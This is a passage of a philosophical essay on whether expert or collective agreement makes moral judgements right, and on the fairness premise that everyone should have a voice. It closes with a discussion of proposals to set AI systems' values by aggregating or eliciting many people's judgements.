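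That study also counts against an earlier finding by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich that philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it or watching someone else do it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group.

These experiments don't show that training in ethics is worthless. A fanatic would give the same answer whatever the order of the cases, so consistent answers aren't necessarily right. The researchers also chose hard cases, and order had less effect on the case with the clearer verdict. Participants' average rating of Push moved only from 5.2 to 5.5 depending on the order, while their rating of Switch moved from 3.2 to 4.2. Even the participants who had to reflect typically spent under two minutes on a case, whereas philosophers develop their views over years and in front of critics. But if expert verdicts are the criterion of what is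 right, the experts must respond to the case and not to its wording, and a doctorate in ethics doesn't seem to guarantee that.

### What philosophers agree on

Even steady judges can't supply a consensus if they disagree. *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers to a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. One question was which general theory of right action they favoured. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a good person would do.

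| Question | Most common answer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Are there moral truths independent of us? | Moral realism, 62% | Anti-realism, 26% |
| Which general theory is right? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |
| Should one divert the trolley? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Should one push the man? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
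| Is early abortion permissible? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |
| Is aesthetic value objective? | Yes, 44% | No, 41% |

The percentages include people who only lean towards an answer, and some people accepted more than one. Many respondents specialise in fields other than ethics, such as logic.

These philosophers have no consensus on capital punishment, so if only their consensus could make an act right or wrong, capital punishment would be neither. They agree more on some practical questions than on theories, as we would expect if people can judge well without knowing what makes their judgements right. *Ethics as a Method* (2024) suggests that they disagree about theories less deeply than it seems, because each traditional theory describes part of morality correctly and goes wrong by claiming to cover the whole. That may be so, and only about two thirds of the philosophers chose exactly one of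 the three theories. But people who accept that each theory is partly right still have to decide which should prevail when the theories conflict, as they do when pushing one man would save five.

Mill's rule that the majority decides would produce more answers. But most of these philosophers are moral realists, so one of those answers would be moral realism, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that expert agreement makes things right.

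### Applying the account to itself

One claim is that a view about value is correct if and only if the experts on value agree on it. This claim is incorrect by its own standard, because it looks like a view about value itself, and moral philosophers, who are presumably among the experts if there are any, don't agree on it. In a PhilPapers survey, only 21 per cent of 1,024 philosophers favoured constructivism, the group of views closest to the idea that people make moral truths by reasoning or agreeing. Even constructivists needn't think that experts' agreement decides what is correct.

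Estlund imagines Branch Davidians who count only their own objections. Their standard passes its own test, but that is little reason to accept it. A standard that fails its own test is worse, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to give it up.

A defender could predict that the experts will agree with him after enough discussion, but he would be relying on an agreement that nobody has seen. He could also say that the realists aren't competent. But unless he can point to an independent fault in them, he would be choosing the judges for their verdict, as Mill would be if he disqualified the man who prefers cards.

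His best reply is that the claim isn't a value judgement. It explains what makes one violinist better than another without ranking any violinists, just as the rule that checkmate wins defines winning in chess without deciding who wins a particular game. Jurors are experts on violin playing, not on theories about the word "better", so it doesn't matter if they disagree about the theory. Similarly, people with good moral judgement need not have the best theory of moral judgement.

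This reply works well for music, where we can identify the jurors by their training and they often agree on who played best. In morality, the defender still has to find the people with good judgement. He also has to support his theory with arguments, such as the argument by elimination, and those arguments are good or bad whether or not experts accept them.

The reply also doesn't protect any advice he bases on the theory. If he tells a debtor to accept a panel's verdict on debt slavery because its members are experts, he is telling the debtor what the debtor ought to do. The debtor can then ask whether the experts agree that he ought to defer to them, whether or not their expertise gives them a right to decide.

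## Why everyone should have a voice

A debtor who asks what gives experts the right to decide about debt slavery wants a say himself, and most people today would think he should have one. They rely on the fairness premise, the assumption that everyone should have a voice in determining values, including the rules they have to live under.

"Voice" can mean several degrees of influence. A king can consider how debt slavery affects a debtor's interests without ever speaking to him. If the king has to hear him before deciding, the debtor has a voice in the ordinary sense. In an assembly he might have a vote, which could count for as much as a creditor's or less. If no law could pass without his consent, he would have a veto. If rightness consists in everyone's actual consensus, each person has a veto, which is much more than most defenders of the fairness premise want. An argument that the debtor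 deserves a hearing may not show that he deserves a vote, let alone an equal one.

### The circle

Suppose someone believes that only the agreement of everyone concerned can make something right, and he objects to an ancient city's law because the slaves had no part in the assembly. His claim that the slaves should have taken part is a judgement about what is right. On his view, only agreement can make that judgement correct, so we need to know whose agreement counts.

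The citizens' agreement can't establish that everyone should have a voice, because they unanimously agreed that only citizens should, which left out the slaves. Suppose a second assembly includes the slaves and unanimously resolves that everyone should have a voice. Each resolution has the consent of everyone in the assembly that passed it. To prefer the second, we must already think it was wrong to leave the slaves out of the first, which is what the agreement was supposed to establish. Appealing to an ideal assembly doesn't help, since we would still have to decide whom to include in it.

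The philosopher Peter Singer's defence of democracy faces a similar problem. He argues that people who insist on their own way of arranging common affairs are each claiming to be dictator, and that an equal say is a fair compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* objects that people may also disagree about whether to vote and how. Settling that by a vote would require an earlier vote on how to hold it, and so on without end.

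A defender of agreement needs a reason for including everyone that doesn't depend on how he defines "agreement". He could say that including everyone is part of what the word means, much as checkmate is part of what we mean by winning at chess. But a slave owner can define it to exclude slaves, even though they have to live with the result.

One can consistently hold that everyone should have a voice whether or not anyone has agreed to this, but that means at least one thing is right without agreement.

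### The experts and the town

The fairness premise, that everyone should have a voice in determining all values, also conflicts with the view that the good is what experts agree in preferring. If the jurors' agreement alone determines who is the best violinist in a competition, most people have no voice in that value. The fairness premise implies that the audience should help to decide, and so should people who have never heard a violin.

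Leaving excellence to the experts and letting everyone decide on the rules that bind them all, which is close to Tugendhat's view since he gives experts no special position in morality, still requires someone to decide which questions belong to the experts. That decision is also about values. Suppose a town can afford either a music school or a new well. The violinists know how much better the playing would become, but they have no special knowledge of whether that is worth an hour's walk for water every day. If the experts decided which questions were theirs, they could claim the law on debt as well.

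The conflict is less serious if everyone helps to choose the experts. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy is a form of rule by people who know better, and that it avoids the usual objections to such rule. Someone who votes for the town's music committee has a voice even though he never judges a violinist. But the experts' authority then depends on the fairness premise, so their agreement can't support that premise.

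### Whether equal shares need a reason

Tugendhat's symmetry thesis might make it unnecessary to prove the premise. The thesis is that an unequal distribution needs a special justification and an equal one does not. He applied it to rights and material goods, and Rosenthal takes it to cover power and opportunities too. A say in common decisions is a good of this kind. If the thesis is correct, the burden is on the citizen to show why he should have more of a say than the slave, and if he can't, they should have an equal say.

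This puts the slave in a strong position. If the citizen points to his education, the slave can reply that nobody can derive an entitlement to rule from being educated. The citizen could make the same reply to any feature the slave named as a reason for equality, but under the symmetry thesis the slave doesn't have to name one.

One of Tugendhat's arguments for the thesis is that there is only one equal distribution and many unequal ones, so someone who merely calls for an unequal distribution hasn't yet proposed anything. For example, there are 91 ways to divide twelve whole loaves among three people, and only one gives them four each. Rosenthal answers that we can say this of any division, so counting can't single out equal shares. Someone who rejects a split of six, four and two hasn't said which of the other 90 he wants either.

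Tugendhat also observed that even an unequal distribution can give some people equal shares. If we share the loaves according to how much each person baked, two people who baked the same amount will get the same. Rosenthal replies that the work then determines all the shares. People who did equal work get equal shares for the same reason that people who did unequal work get unequal ones, so equal shares need a justification like any others. Even Aristotle accepted that we should treat like cases alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) notes, but he didn't think that natural slaves and free men were alike.

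A presumption of equality is therefore unnecessary once we know which features matter. *Distribution and ignorance* (2019) likewise argues that the presumption applies only when we are ignorant. Rosenthal thinks that if we have no idea which features matter, the consistent conclusion is that no distribution is better justified than any other. Equal shares seem justified by default only because we assume that one of the distributions must be just.

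Tugendhat's deeper reason for the thesis was that a moral justification has to hold equally for everyone. Rosenthal argues that this condition is hard to meet and, even if met, doesn't lead to equal shares, because it concerns how strongly people are motivated to accept a distribution. A ploughman who needs eight loaves and a clerk who needs four may have equally strong motives to accept a split of eight and four, but very unequal motives to accept six each. Equal shares would follow only with further assumptions, such as that people have the same needs, abilities and starting positions. Rosenthal suspects that the condition appeals only to people who already give equality priority, this time among motives instead of goods. Tugendhat conceded in 2006 that his argument might be circular in this way.

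Stark (2018), in *The Presumption of Equality*, finds several recent arguments for the presumption unsound. One starts from the equal worth of persons, which she thinks is compatible with many distributions, including a lottery in which the winner takes everything. Equal worth seems compatible with many distributions of power too. If a city chose a king for life by drawing lots, everyone would have had the same chance, so anyone who prefers an equal vote has to explain what is wrong with the lottery.

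### A drive of 100 kilometres

The symmetry thesis still seems plausible, since "Why should you have more than I?" sounds like a better question than "Why should we have the same?" Rosenthal traces part of its appeal to a general principle that we need a reason to treat things differently. In probability theory, this is called the principle of indifference. If exactly one of six things must happen and we have no reason to expect any one more than another, we give each a probability of one in six.

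Rosenthal uses an example to show what goes wrong. A man has driven 100 kilometres, and all we know is that he took between one and two hours. It seems equally likely that he took more or less than an hour and a half, so we spread the probability evenly over the possible times. But his average speed must then have been between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, and it seems equally likely that it was above or below 75.

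These two answers contradict each other. At 75 kilometres an hour the drive takes an hour and twenty minutes. The chance that he took less than that is one in three if we treat all times alike, but one in two if we treat all speeds alike. We can't be neutral about both, because being neutral about one makes us biased about the other. According to Rosenthal, nobody has found a rule for choosing between them that isn't arbitrary, and such contradictions had largely discredited the principle by the early twentieth century.

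Equality in morality faces a similar difficulty. If everyone has an equal right to acquire property, some people will almost certainly end up with far more of it than others. Rosenthal admits that this depends on how people behave and isn't a logical contradiction, so a theory could give one kind of equality priority. But that priority would need a reason, and the principle that equal shares need no reason can't provide one when both sides want equal shares of different things.

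### Three villages and a dam

Deciding who should have equal shares is as difficult as deciding what they should have equal shares of. Suppose three villages with 60, 30 and 10 inhabitants lie on the same river. Everyone in the largest village wants a dam (option A). Everyone in the other two wants to leave the river alone (option B).

| What we make equal | Support for A | Support for B | Result |
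|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each person | 60 | 40 | Build the dam |
| Weight of each village | 1 | 2 | Leave the river alone |
| Each person's chance of getting their way | 50% | 50% | Toss a coin |

The largest village has six times as many people as the smallest, so giving villages equal weight gives their inhabitants unequal weight, and vice versa. Under either rule the losers can complain of unequal treatment, so we can't decide whether to build the dam just from the principle that everyone should have an equal voice.

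A natural reply is that people matter, not villages. Rosenthal finds this convincing at first, because it is people who have to accept and obey a rule. But he points out that Tugendhat also spoke of every community's human right to have its normative identity respected, provided its norms harm nobody. If the dam would flood the smallest village's burial ground, that village seems to have a claim that ten scattered individuals wouldn't have. I would still explain the claim by what the graves mean to the ten people who live there, which favours counting people. But this is a view about what matters, and it doesn't follow from the idea of equality.

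Rosenthal finds one formal argument for equal shares. If there is a right distribution and we don't know what it is, equal shares minimize the largest possible error. Suppose two people share 100 coins, and we measure the error by adding up how far each person's share is from the right one. With 50 each, the worst case is that one of them should have had everything, an error of 50 + 50 = 100. With 70 and 30, the worst case is that the person with 30 should have had everything, an error of 70 + 70 = 140. Equal shares also have the smallest error on average.

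This is a sensible reason to split the coins evenly, but it assumes that a right distribution exists. If we have no standard of rightness, Rosenthal notes, we could just as reasonably draw lots or leave everyone with what they already have. Leaving things as they are would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change them, which would favour the slave owner. The argument doesn't settle the dispute about the dam either, because equal weight per person minimises the largest error in what each person gets, and equal weight per village does the same for villages.

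### What the other defences support

Some philosophers defend an equal voice without presuming equality. One defence starts from respect for people's autonomy, their ability to shape their own lives. In *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, Marmor (2003) imagines a father who plans a skiing holiday for himself and his teenage daughter, and correctly judges what she would enjoy. If he never asked her, she can still complain that he didn't, even though he considered her interests.

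Sarah's complaint supports giving her a voice, but it doesn't show that she should have as much say as her father. Marmor gets from respect for autonomy to an equal vote by adding that people take part in politics as citizens, and that citizens should have equal rights. He leaves open why people deserve equal respect. He also recognizes that autonomy matters most where choosing for oneself is more important than choosing correctly. That is true of a decision about a holiday but not of one about debt slavery, because the debtor's freedom matters more than the creditors' chance to make up their own minds.

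Other philosophers appeal to equal status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Niko Kolodny's argument that people with more power to use force on others also have a higher standing, because that power usually determines who gets the other powers. It also describes the view that people need to be able to see that others treat them as equals. Since we all judge one another's interests with some bias, a ruler's assurance that he has weighed everyone's interests fairly isn't enough. But anyone can see that each citizen has one vote. Viehoff (2014) makes a related argument in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that a person should obey a law because everyone had an equal say in making it, and disobeying would fail to respect that equality.

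This defence supports an equal vote better than the others do. It explains what is wrong with choosing a king by lot, since he would stand above everyone else after the draw. It also explains what is wrong with Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. A labourer with one vote would have a voice, but he would rank below his neighbour with three in law. But the defence depends on the premise that nobody should stand above anybody else, which the slave owner denies.

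A more practical defence of giving everyone a voice is that people with power tend to neglect those without it. The encyclopedia reports that after African Americans regained the right to vote in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state than before. It also quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. This is good evidence for giving everyone some power, but the defence doesn't always support equal votes. Ten people in a small village could have equal votes and still be outvoted every time by larger villages, so they might need guaranteed rights or extra seats. And if a kind king protected debtors better than an assembly would, the defence would support rule by the king, although his subjects couldn't vote him out if he stopped being kind.

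Including everyone may also lead to better decisions. The American philosopher John Dewey argued that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problems are. That is a reason to hear everyone, including the debtor who explains about his ancestors' graves. But if some people judge better than others, the aim of making better decisions could also be a reason to give them more votes. A common objection is that any test of competence will tend to select people from similar backgrounds, whose shared biases may outweigh what they know, though this depends on the test. Like Condorcet's theorem, this defence works only if there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote.

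Of the arguments for giving everyone a voice, the argument from stability makes the fewest moral assumptions. Williams (2022), in *The Problem of Political Credibility*, writes that liberal democracies tend to keep voting more attractive than violent revolt. A slave owner who cares only about his own safety could accept this argument. But it gives him a reason to share power only with people who could otherwise revolt. If the slaves are few, unarmed and scattered over distant farms, it gives him no reason to share power with them or even consider their interests.

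### Knowing better and having the right to rule

An old argument against giving everyone a vote is that some people know better. As *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets it out, political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that only a few people know them.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that there are true answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Although a surgeon knows far more than her patient, she is allowed to operate mainly because he has consented. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise alone the expert/boss fallacy.

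Estlund thinks a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is acceptable to people with a wide range of reasonable views, including many mistaken ones. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that Catholics could be right about what the law should require and still not be the legitimate bosses of everyone else, and he says the same about economists. Majority rule also means that some people rule over others, but in a passage that Landa and Pevnick quote, Estlund says that rule by experts adds an "invidious comparison" between those who are fit to rule and those who aren't.

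The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose reply appears in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that badly informed and irrational people are not entitled to power over others, which is what a vote gives them. He can argue this without claiming that experts are entitled to rule. His argument has some force, since none of us would want a jury that ignored the evidence. But someone would have to decide which voters are incompetent, and people would disagree about that as much as they disagree about who the experts are.

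*Authority and Expertise* also argues against rule by experts, but without requiring that everyone could accept their claims. Obeying an expert makes sense when it compensates for our poor judgement, but only if we don't need that same judgement to follow the expert. A farmer who can't tell a good law on loans from a bad one may be no better at telling which adviser understands loans. Estlund's book opens with Mill's remark that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight, but "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is".

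These arguments remove an objection to equal votes, but they don't yet show why votes should be equal. Estlund doesn't think fairness alone can show this. If we only wanted a fair procedure, he says, we could toss a coin, which is cheaper than an election and gives everyone equal influence because no one has any. We wouldn't accept that. He concludes that we want people's views to count partly because we expect them to lead to better decisions than a coin toss would. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdicts bind us even when they are wrong, but wouldn't if the court reached them at random.

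Estlund is surely right about trials. But suppose 95 of a town's 100 inhabitants want to paint the town hall white and five want it yellow. There is probably no correct colour, but tossing a coin would still be odd. It seems wrong because it ignores what people want. Estlund's example shows that fairness has to mean more than equal chances, but it doesn't show that the missing element is always the quality of the decision.

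### Who "everyone" is

A group can't decide by voting who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote. *Democracy*, in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, separates three issues: how many of a group's members should take part, whether non-members may too, and where the group's boundaries lie.

One proposal is to include everyone who has to obey the decision. That brings in the slaves, but leaves out people in a neighbouring country whose fields will dry up when the villages build their dam. Another proposal is to include everyone the decision affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear what "affects" means. Suppose you can either rescue a drowning man or buy a chocolate bar. Your choice seems to affect him even if you walk away and nothing changes for him. But then you also affect poor people on another continent whenever you buy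 a chocolate bar, since you could have sent them the money, and they can't all have a vote on it. The neighbouring country may not need a vote on the dam either, if it can negotiate for a share of the water.

Children belong to the group on any of these proposals. Tugendhat's moral community consists of persons, meaning rational beings who can act and ask for reasons, and a newborn can't yet do either. A ten-year-old can do both to some extent, so it seems right to consider a child's interests from birth and to give her more of a voice as she grows up. Denying children the vote doesn't create a lower class the way slavery does, because childhood is temporary.

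Future people will be able to ask for reasons only after the decision has been made. If 100 villagers are deciding whether to cut down a forest, and the next ten generations will each have 100 members, an equal vote for everyone affected would leave the living outnumbered by ten to one. Someone alive would have to cast the other 1,000 votes, and nobody could check whether those people would have voted the same way. We can consider their interests, and we could appoint someone to speak for them, but neither would give them a voice. Rosenthal mentions future people as one of the cases any theory of equal treatment has to settle, and asks whether distance in time plays the same role as distance in space.

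Animals can suffer, but they will never take part in a discussion. Most people think a donkey's pain matters even if nobody mentions it, which would not be true if having a voice were what mattered most. For animals, babies and future people, considering their interests seems to come first, and having a voice is one way for those who can speak to get their interests considered.

People with abhorrent views are able to speak, but Estlund says that objections from someone who believes his race has a right to rule others carry no moral weight. He calls it "an oddly amoral view" to require justifications that Nazis could accept. He disqualifies only the objections, so the person who makes them could keep his vote. A society can also limit what votes may do. On the view that people must be able to see that they count as equals, a majority has no right to take away some citizens' democratic rights,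 so creditors may vote in the assembly but may not vote to exclude the debtors from it.

Someone who thinks that everyone's agreement makes things right has to discount a racist's refusal, as Rawls discounts the refusal of people who reject fair terms. But doing so means judging the racist's view to be wrong before there is any agreement.

### An unproved starting point

Defenders of the fairness premise can reply that every theory has to start somewhere, and many say so openly. Valentini assumes that justice demands equal respect for persons. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan, whom Stark discusses, calls the equal moral agency of persons a starting intuition and says he hasn't argued for it. When critics complained that Estlund had merely stipulated part of his acceptability requirement, he answered in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) that there can be several reasons for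 leaving steps in a theory undefended.

The reply is reasonable up to a point, because everyone, including moral realists, relies on some judgements they can't derive from anything else. But Aristotle could have said that natural slavery was his starting point, so we need a way to compare starting points, and we can ask how well each one fits our other beliefs. Aristotle's view requires a difference between the souls of masters and slaves, which he admitted is harder to see than a difference between bodies, and it would fail if the slaves turned out to manage their own lives well. The fairness premise doesn't depend on any such discovery. It also explains why so many different exclusions seem wrong, from slavery to denying women the vote. These are good reasons to prefer it, although the second wouldn't persuade someone who saw nothing wrong with those exclusions.

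A realist can accept the premise on these terms without changing his theory. Accepting it is much harder for someone who holds that agreement is the only source of value. Once he grants that the slaves should have had a voice regardless of what anyone had agreed, he needs a new argument to show that whipping them wasn't also wrong regardless of agreement.

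## Setting the values of AI systems by collective judgement

People who build AI systems have to decide whose values the systems should follow. A chatbot that answers a question about abortion has to give some considerations more weight than others, and people disagree about which ones matter most. "Alignment" means making an AI system act on the right values or intentions. Several researchers have proposed finding those values by collecting many people's judgements, and each proposal relies on some version of the fairness premise.

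### The same scale for everyone

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI that has a model of each person accurate enough to predict how they would rate any possible future from 0 to 1. The AI averages these ratings and works towards the futures with the highest average. For young children, it uses the ratings of their parents or guardians.

Hibbard admits there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's ratings, since one person's 0.7 may not mean the same as another's. But he argues that if we couldn't combine people's values at all, the AI could follow only one person's, and a powerful AI would make that person a dictator. He thinks letting everyone rate on a scale with the same top and bottom is a fair way to settle disagreements, and he compares it to one person, one vote.

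Most of us would prefer this to a dictatorship, but an equal scale can still permit slavery, as Ferber's test of happiness could. Suppose slavery makes bread slightly cheaper, so each citizen rates life with slavery at 0.71 and life without it at 0.70, while each slave rates them at 0.1 and 0.7. With 50 citizens per slave, abolition lowers the citizens' total rating by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 and raises the slave's by 0.6, so the AI frees the slaves. With 70 citizens per slave, abolition lowers the citizens' total by 0.7, so the AI keeps slavery.

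Hibbard considers a rule based on Rawls's concern for the worst off, under which the AI would try to raise the lowest rating anyone gives. He rejects it partly because even the most progressive societies also help people who are not the worst off, and partly because nothing could satisfy some people. He settles on a compromise in which raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount. Averaging the square roots of the ratings would have this effect.

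| What the AI maximises | 50 citizens per slave | 70 citizens per slave | 99 citizens per slave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | Frees the slaves | Keeps slavery | Keeps slavery |
| Average square root of the ratings | Frees the slaves | Frees the slaves | Keeps slavery |
| Lowest rating | Frees the slaves | Frees the slaves | Frees the slaves |

The ratings themselves can't tell us which of these rules to use, so whoever chooses the rule makes a moral judgement on everyone's behalf.

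An AI that aims for high ratings could also get them by making people easier to please, much as slave owners can bring up slaves to accept slavery. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes that people as they are now rate the future. He would update their values regularly, because nobody would want the world today to be run on the prejudices of past centuries. But the AI would then follow any change in people's values, even one for the worse.

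Hibbard also suggests that the people already included could decide by consensus which new beings to include. If the ancient city's citizens had started with only themselves, they could have used this rule to exclude the slaves forever. Hibbard avoids that result by starting with all living humans, but then consensus isn't what justifies including them.

### What people would want if they knew more

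People sometimes ask for things they don't really want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. If you give Fred box A, you have done what he asked, but not what he would have asked if he had known where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had matured together for longer and "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people, when his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and his decision would horrify him if he hated Steve less. The AI would therefore not count the murder as something Fred wants.

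The AI would act only where people's idealised wishes agree strongly enough. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might override a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would also need more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the proposal, suggests that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips.

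Everyone now alive would have a share in the result. Yudkowsky defended this more on grounds of fairness and peace than of truth. If the programmers used only their own wishes, everyone else would have a motive to fight over who got to build the AI. He also argued that if members of al-Qaeda were building it, we would want them to consult all of humanity, so we should do the same.

The al-Qaeda example is a good argument for anyone who wants a rule that both sides could follow. But someone who is sure his own values are better can want al-Qaeda to consult everyone without wanting to do so himself. Like the argument that votes prevent revolts, the argument from peace gives no reason to include people too weak to fight. Some defenders of the proposal accept this in the case of animals, which can neither help nor hinder the building of an AI. They expect that better-informed humans would want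 the AI to treat animals well. Critics reply that this leaves animals dependent on human goodwill, although they too can suffer.

Yudkowsky doesn't propose testing the result against anything except what people would want. This raises the problem of describing ideal conditions without building the right answer into them. His appeal to the people we wish we were helps with Fred, who wishes he were free of hatred, but it may not help with the contented steward, who might wish only to be more loyal to his owner. The proposal gives much better protection to slaves who would object, because strong opposition makes the AI less likely to act.

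It would also be hard for anyone to check what the AI had worked out. Yudkowsky says that people shouldn't claim to know what a friend really wants if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because we are too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. He holds the AI to different rules, and accepts that our present selves might not understand some of our idealised wishes. He wants the AI to be much more cautious about acting on such wishes than about heeding warnings from our idealised selves.

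### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find principles that people widely hold to be fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He thinks it very unlikely that any theory we now have is completely true, and that even if someone found a completely true one, they couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. Building it into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who disagree.

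One way to find shared principles for AI is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, for which philosophers have found support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But people agree more widely on rights against violence than on rights to goods such as health care, and a ban on violence doesn't tell an AI which goals to pursue. Agreement on principles written specifically for AI is also limited. As Gabriel reports, Jobin and colleagues compared 84 AI ethics documents in 2019 and found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the documents differed over what the principles meant, and companies had written more of them than any other group.

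Another way is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were or what they believed. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would probably want humans to be able to control it. They might also insist that it benefit the worst off.

We could also let people vote. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about how a chatbot should answer a woman who is considering an abortion. One wants it to give only medical facts, another wants it to ask about her values, and the third wants it to refer her to a counsellor.

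| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts | Values | Counsellor |
| 2 | Values | Counsellor | Facts |
| 3 | Counsellor | Facts | Values |

Two thirds of the people prefer facts to values, two thirds prefer values to a counsellor, and two thirds prefer a counsellor to facts. Whichever answer the developers choose, a majority prefers another. Condorcet discovered this problem, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one of a few seemingly reasonable conditions. Gabriel doesn't take this as a reason to give up on voting, since discussion can still show which proposals have the most support.

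Gabriel also wants the process to allow for widespread moral error. People accepted serious injustices in the past and may be doing the same now, so he thinks tying AI too closely to present-day morality would be a mistake. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with looking for principles that people widely consider fair. The ancient city's citizens presumably considered their law on debt slavery fair. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, but he can say the citizens were wrong only if that conviction is correct and not just widespread.

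### Agreed norms for each use of AI

There is a mathematical argument for adding up people's preferences, which Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out before criticising it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered people whose preferences are consistent enough for us to represent each person's by a number, called a utility, for every outcome. Suppose the AI's preferences are equally consistent, everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility U must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

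U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An AI that gave a king a weight of one and everybody else a weight of zero would still prefer whatever everybody preferred, because the king is one of them. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by imagining someone who has an equal chance of being any member of society. So the theorem doesn't prove the fairness premise, and Harsanyi had to add something like it.

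Tan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences are consistent enough for the theorem to apply, or that we can compare them on a single scale. They also think that the preferences researchers collect often fail to measure what we care about. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the ones they prefer. If nine out of ten raters choose a joke because it is funny and don't notice its antisemitic allusion, training will favour the joke, though the nine might have agreed with the tenth if she had explained the allusion.

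Tan and colleagues propose that the people concerned negotiate norms for each role an AI plays, instead of having their preferences added up. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should serve its user without harming other people. Where an AI hardly affects anyone else, people who disagree can each run their own, so they have much less to agree on.

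Only people with a stake in how the AI behaves have a voice in these negotiations. Tan and colleagues give a practical reason for including them, that everyone can gain from cooperation. They also suggest a moral reason similar to Scanlon's, that norms should be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. For instance, writers could have a veto over an AI that copies their published stories, even if most readers might enjoy it.

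These two reasons can lead to different results. The famine loan left both the creditor and the debtor better off, but the debtor had good grounds to reject its terms. If norms must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject, the loan should be judged by the strength of those grounds, not by his agreement. Tan and colleagues lean towards the more demanding version. They also distinguish a rule for combining preferences from the standard that makes a result right, so they can say that a procedure went wrong even when everyone followed it.

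### Asking people which value is wiser

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tested a method called Collective Constitutional AI. It asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers favoured statements supported by groups with different voting patterns, and used them to train a model. About half of the ideas in the public's list were also in Anthropic's own. The resulting model was about as capable as one trained on the company's principles, and it showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories. Those tests were a check on the model separate from public agreement, but they covered only one kind of fault.

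Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that many of the statements people agreed on were vague, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people who disagree completely about abortion can both vote for a chatbot that does the right thing, so their agreement doesn't help the chatbot answer a question about abortion.

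Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to help groups find agreement on particular political questions. Participants wrote their opinions, the system drafted a group statement, and it revised the draft after they criticised it. In results published in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. These results are impressive as mediation, but the participants sent their opinions to a machine instead of arguing with one another, and Habermas thought that agreement shows a norm is right only if people have convinced each other.

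Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get more than slogans from the participants in their trial. Each participant first chose one of three questions for a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent asked about a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework. The third was about the weapons rioters used on 6 January.

A chatbot then interviewed the participant about what an AI should consider in answering. If a participant said "Abortion is murder", it might ask what she had paid attention to when making similar choices, or what someone she admired would pay attention to. It tried to leave out anything that mattered only as a means to something else. When you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, for example, you need it to be open, but you value being able to talk there. The chatbot wrote the remaining considerations on a "values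 card", which the participant could correct. One consideration was whether the AI could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to.

Next, a language model wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from acting on one participant's value to acting on another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The participants agreed, for instance, that helping users put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints. Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" to mean that someone who has learned to help people in this way no longer needs the list, because she now sees what was important about it or can balance it against other concerns.

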